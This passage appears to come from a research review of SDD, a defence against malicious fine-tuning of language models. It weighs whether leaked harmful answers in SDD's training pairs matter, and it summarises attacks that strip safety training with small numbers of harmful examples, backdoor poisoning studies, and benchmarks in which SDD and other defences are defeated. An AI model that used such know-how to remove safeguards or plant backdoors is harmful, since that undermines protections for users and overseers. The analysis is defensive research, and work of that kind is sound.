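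Under SDD, an attack should also ruin the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues measured these with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The chat model scored 46.35 originally and 47.04 after SDD. Benign fine-tuning on ordinary conversations then raised the score to 49.14, while malicious fine-tuning lowered it to 29.33, not far above the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Llama2-7b with SDD fell from 45.78 to 25.79. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, the chat model fell from 33.00 to 13.80. Lost knowledge cannot fully explain a score so far below chance. The model may have had trouble with the answer format or favoured certain options.

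These falls are expected under SDD's argument, but the comparison lacks a control because Chen and colleagues do not report how the undefended models scored on MMLU after the same malicious fine-tuning. Undefended models' scores can also drop sharply. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without regard to its abilities, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, dropped from 59% to 18%. Part of the fall in SDD's experiments may therefore come from the attack alone.

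### What the results leave open about leaks

Chen and colleagues do not report any runs without the filter or at a second threshold, or how many leaks there were before or after filtering. SDD might have done just as well on unfiltered pairs, or better on pairs from a stricter filter.

After SDD and before any attack, 15.1% of Llama2-7b's answers had the worst score, down from 26.7% before SDD. Leaks may have contributed, but this model had never learned to refuse, and the low learning rate may simply have left some of the old behaviour in place. The grading may also have been wrong in a few cases. The chat model gave 0% worst-score answers. If both models trained on the same pairs, this weakly suggests that the starting model matters more than any leaks in those pairs. Leaks may also have affected both models, with the chat model's earlier refusal training hiding the effect. The published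 figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because SDD's training takes only 500 steps. A researcher could train one model on unfiltered pairs, one on filtered pairs and one on hand-checked pairs. A few leaks may have too small an effect to measure, so the researcher could also train models on data with known numbers of added leaks to see how the harm grows with the count. Results vary between training runs, so each version would need several. Each would also need far more test prompts than the figures above seem to be based on, because distinguishing a harmfulness rate of 15% from one of 20% takes roughly 900 prompts per model.

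Results also depend on the prompts used. A leak might change how the model responds only to the instruction it came with, change how it responds to similar instructions too, or make it more willing to help with harmful requests in general. A standard benchmark would probably miss the first effect because it is unlikely to contain the exact instructions whose training responses leaked information. The test should include those instructions, reworded versions of them, and unrelated harmful requests, with results reported separately for each group.

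### How much a few leaks could matter

In SDD's tests, ten harmful examples were enough to undo the undefended chat model's refusals. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained their own safety-aligned version of Llama-2-7B using about 7,700 safety examples. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmful pairs raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.33% to 64.00%.

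In both cases, though, the model trained only on harmful examples at that stage. At the base rate assumed earlier, SDD's 8,000 pairs would contain about eight leaks, or 0.1% of the data. Over one and a half passes, these would appear about 12 times, so about 12 of the 500 training steps would include one. The other 23 pairs in each of those batches would train the model to give an unhelpful answer.

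Diluting harmful data with harmless data does not always protect a model. *SPARD* fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on a mixture of one harmful example for every ten mathematics problems. Averaged over four sources of harmful data, the share of harmful answers rose from 19.0% to 87.9%. In a similar experiment with science questions it rose only to 40.3%, although that run also made fewer passes through the data. Hossain and colleagues tested a mixture with 2% harmful data and scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 with a defence called Booster, and 0.07 after they tuned Booster's settings against this particular attack. But 2% is 20 times the share of harmful data that eight leaks would represent, and the researchers had searched for the attack settings that did the most damage.

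For backdoor attacks, the number of harmful documents may matter more than their share of the training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, and an attacker can install one by adding poisoned documents to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across these sizes. They report the same pattern for fine-tuning.

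If this applied to leaks, eight leaks would do about as much damage among 80,000 pairs as among 8,000. A larger data set would then be more dangerous, because random matching, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, would produce 80 leaks instead of eight. The builder would have to make the filter stricter as the data grew.

There are good reasons to doubt that findings about poisoned training data apply to accidental leaks. Poisoned documents all teach the same behaviour, so they reinforce one another, while accidental leaks would concern different requests and give different kinds of help. Clean documents do little to counteract a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. In SDD's data, however, nearly every pair without a leak trains the model to answer a harmful instruction with something useless, which should counteract the leaks. The help in a leak is also often mild, such as general advice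 about locks.

Eight scattered leaks would therefore probably have little effect on the model's general behaviour. But several leaks in one category could reinforce one another, as poisoned documents do. The model could also memorise and repeat a leaked answer, but this is unlikely after one or two exposures at SDD's learning rate.

### Experiments that varied similarity

A few studies have measured similarity in training data and then tested the resulting models. Hsiung and colleagues compared safety examples, meaning harmful prompts with safe answers, with the data used for ordinary or malicious fine-tuning, as did *SPARD*. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Accidental Misalignment*) looked for features of fine-tuning data, including semantic similarity, that are associated with weaker safeguards. The table shows which texts each study compares.

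| Study or method | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| SDD's filter | Harmful instruction | The unrelated answer paired with it |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Safety example | Example from later fine-tuning |
| *SPARD* | Safety example | Example from fine-tuning that happens at the same time |
| Pandey and colleagues | Prompt | The answer written for it |

#### Safety training that comes first

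Hsiung and colleagues ranked safety examples by their similarity to the data for a planned fine-tuning task, using the hidden states of a model without safety training. They then trained models on the most similar, least similar or randomly selected examples, fine-tuned them on the task and measured how often they gave unsafe answers. The models trained on the least similar examples usually stayed safer. The largest gap in unsafe answers was 10.33 percentage points (80.33% versus 70.00%), for Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on summaries of chat messages.

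The proposed explanation is that similar data activates the same internal pathways, so later training overwrites the weights responsible for safety. In a run with 100 harmful examples, the model with similar safety data did become unsafe slightly faster, reaching 83.33% after 15 steps compared with 78.00%.

The evidence is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. After training on harmful pairs, Llama-2-7B scored 69.67% if its 5,000 safety examples were dissimilar and 67.00% if they were similar. Nearly all the scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that there were 300 test prompts and that this gap is only eight answers. Many of the other gaps for the 7B model are similar in size. For the 13B model, some of the difference existed before the fine-tuning. Averaged over the four tasks, the models with 5,000 similar safety examples started at 16.67%,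 and those with dissimilar ones started at 10.33%.

For SDD, the closest equivalent would be the similarity between its pairs and an attacker's pairs of harmful instructions and harmful answers. The filter removes some answers that resemble harmful instructions, so it might make the data slightly less similar to the attacker's. By Hsiung and colleagues' reasoning, this would make the defence a little more durable. But the filter leaves the instructions unchanged and replaces only a small share of the answers, so any effect is probably small.

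#### Safety examples used during fine-tuning

*SPARD* reports nearly the opposite result in a different setting. Its method is for companies that sell fine-tuning, which can add safety examples while training a model on a customer's data. That data may include harmful examples. When the safety examples had low similarity to the customer's data, 68.8% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful. This fell to 11.4% at moderate to high similarity but rose to 16.6% for the most similar examples. *SPARD* attributes the rise to a lack of variety, because the most similar examples all cover the same few kinds of harm.

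They also ran the selection rules of Hsiung and colleagues in their own setting. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers in 82.11% of cases when the safety examples were dissimilar and 74.62% when they were similar. When they added a step that corrects the weights whenever the model does too badly on safety examples, the rates fell to 58.82% and 16.51%, a much wider gap. But random selection gave 15.85%, so choosing the most similar examples had no advantage over it. Only a selection that balanced similarity with variety did clearly better, at 9.45%.

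Timing may explain the disagreement. Safety examples used during fine-tuning can directly counteract harmful examples on the same subject, whereas safety training that comes first, as in SDD, has no further influence once the later training begins. Neither study shows whether an answer should be similar to its instruction.

#### Prompts and their own answers

Of the three analyses, only the one by Pandey and colleagues makes the same kind of comparison as SDD's filter. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six data sets and measured how often three automated methods could get each model to comply with harmful requests. The average success rate was 18.8% for the original model. It rose to between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on general, engineering, legal or cybersecurity data, and to 42.5% and 61.7% after training on the two harmful data sets.

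The cosine similarity between prompts and answers had almost no relationship with these rates (rank correlation 0.038, p = 0.881). The toxicity of the answers, as rated by a classifier, had a correlation of 0.701. This fits the view that harm depends on what an answer contains rather than on how closely it resembles the prompt.

However, the analysis provides little evidence about leaks. The p-values correspond to 18 data points, evidently one for each combination of six data sets and three methods, so each feature has only six separate values. Two of the six data sets are openly harmful and probably account for most of the strong correlations. More importantly, the analysis compares averages for whole data sets. Eight leaks among 8,000 pairs would barely change the average similarity, even if each leak had a very high score. Each answer was also written for its own prompt, so the data contains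 no random matches.

### Whether the defence lasts

Two papers from 2026 test SDD against more persistent attackers. Hossain and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as part of *TamperBench*. For each attack, they searched over many settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model among those that lost no more than 10% of their MMLU-Pro score.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, SDD's average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the score without any defence, which was 0.85 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This result is especially damaging for SDD because SDD is supposed to force the attacker to choose between a harmful model and a capable one, and the limit on lost ability means that the attacker got both in these tests.

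The models, the attacks and SDD's learning rate differ from those in the original paper. Any leaks in Hossain and colleagues' training pairs could have weakened SDD. Such leaks are unlikely to be the main reason it failed, because three other defences that do not rely on random matching, including Booster, also ended within 0.04 of the undefended models. None of the seven defences withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

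*A Few Steps Further* examines what happens when an attacker continues training. It covers six defences, including SDD, on four models, one of them the Llama 2 chat model from SDD's experiments. Each combination was run at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, 12 of them with SDD. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

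In several runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which is the outcome SDD is meant to produce. Overall, though, most of the defences delayed the return of harmful behaviour without preventing it. According to the paper, this is because each defence prepares the model for a limited kind of attack, and nothing maintains the protection after release.

If a determined attacker can remove SDD's protection, a few leaks in the training data add little to what that attacker can do. Leaks matter more when people use the released model unmodified, so tests of the filter should begin with the model's answers before any attack, especially its answers to instructions whose training responses contained leaks.
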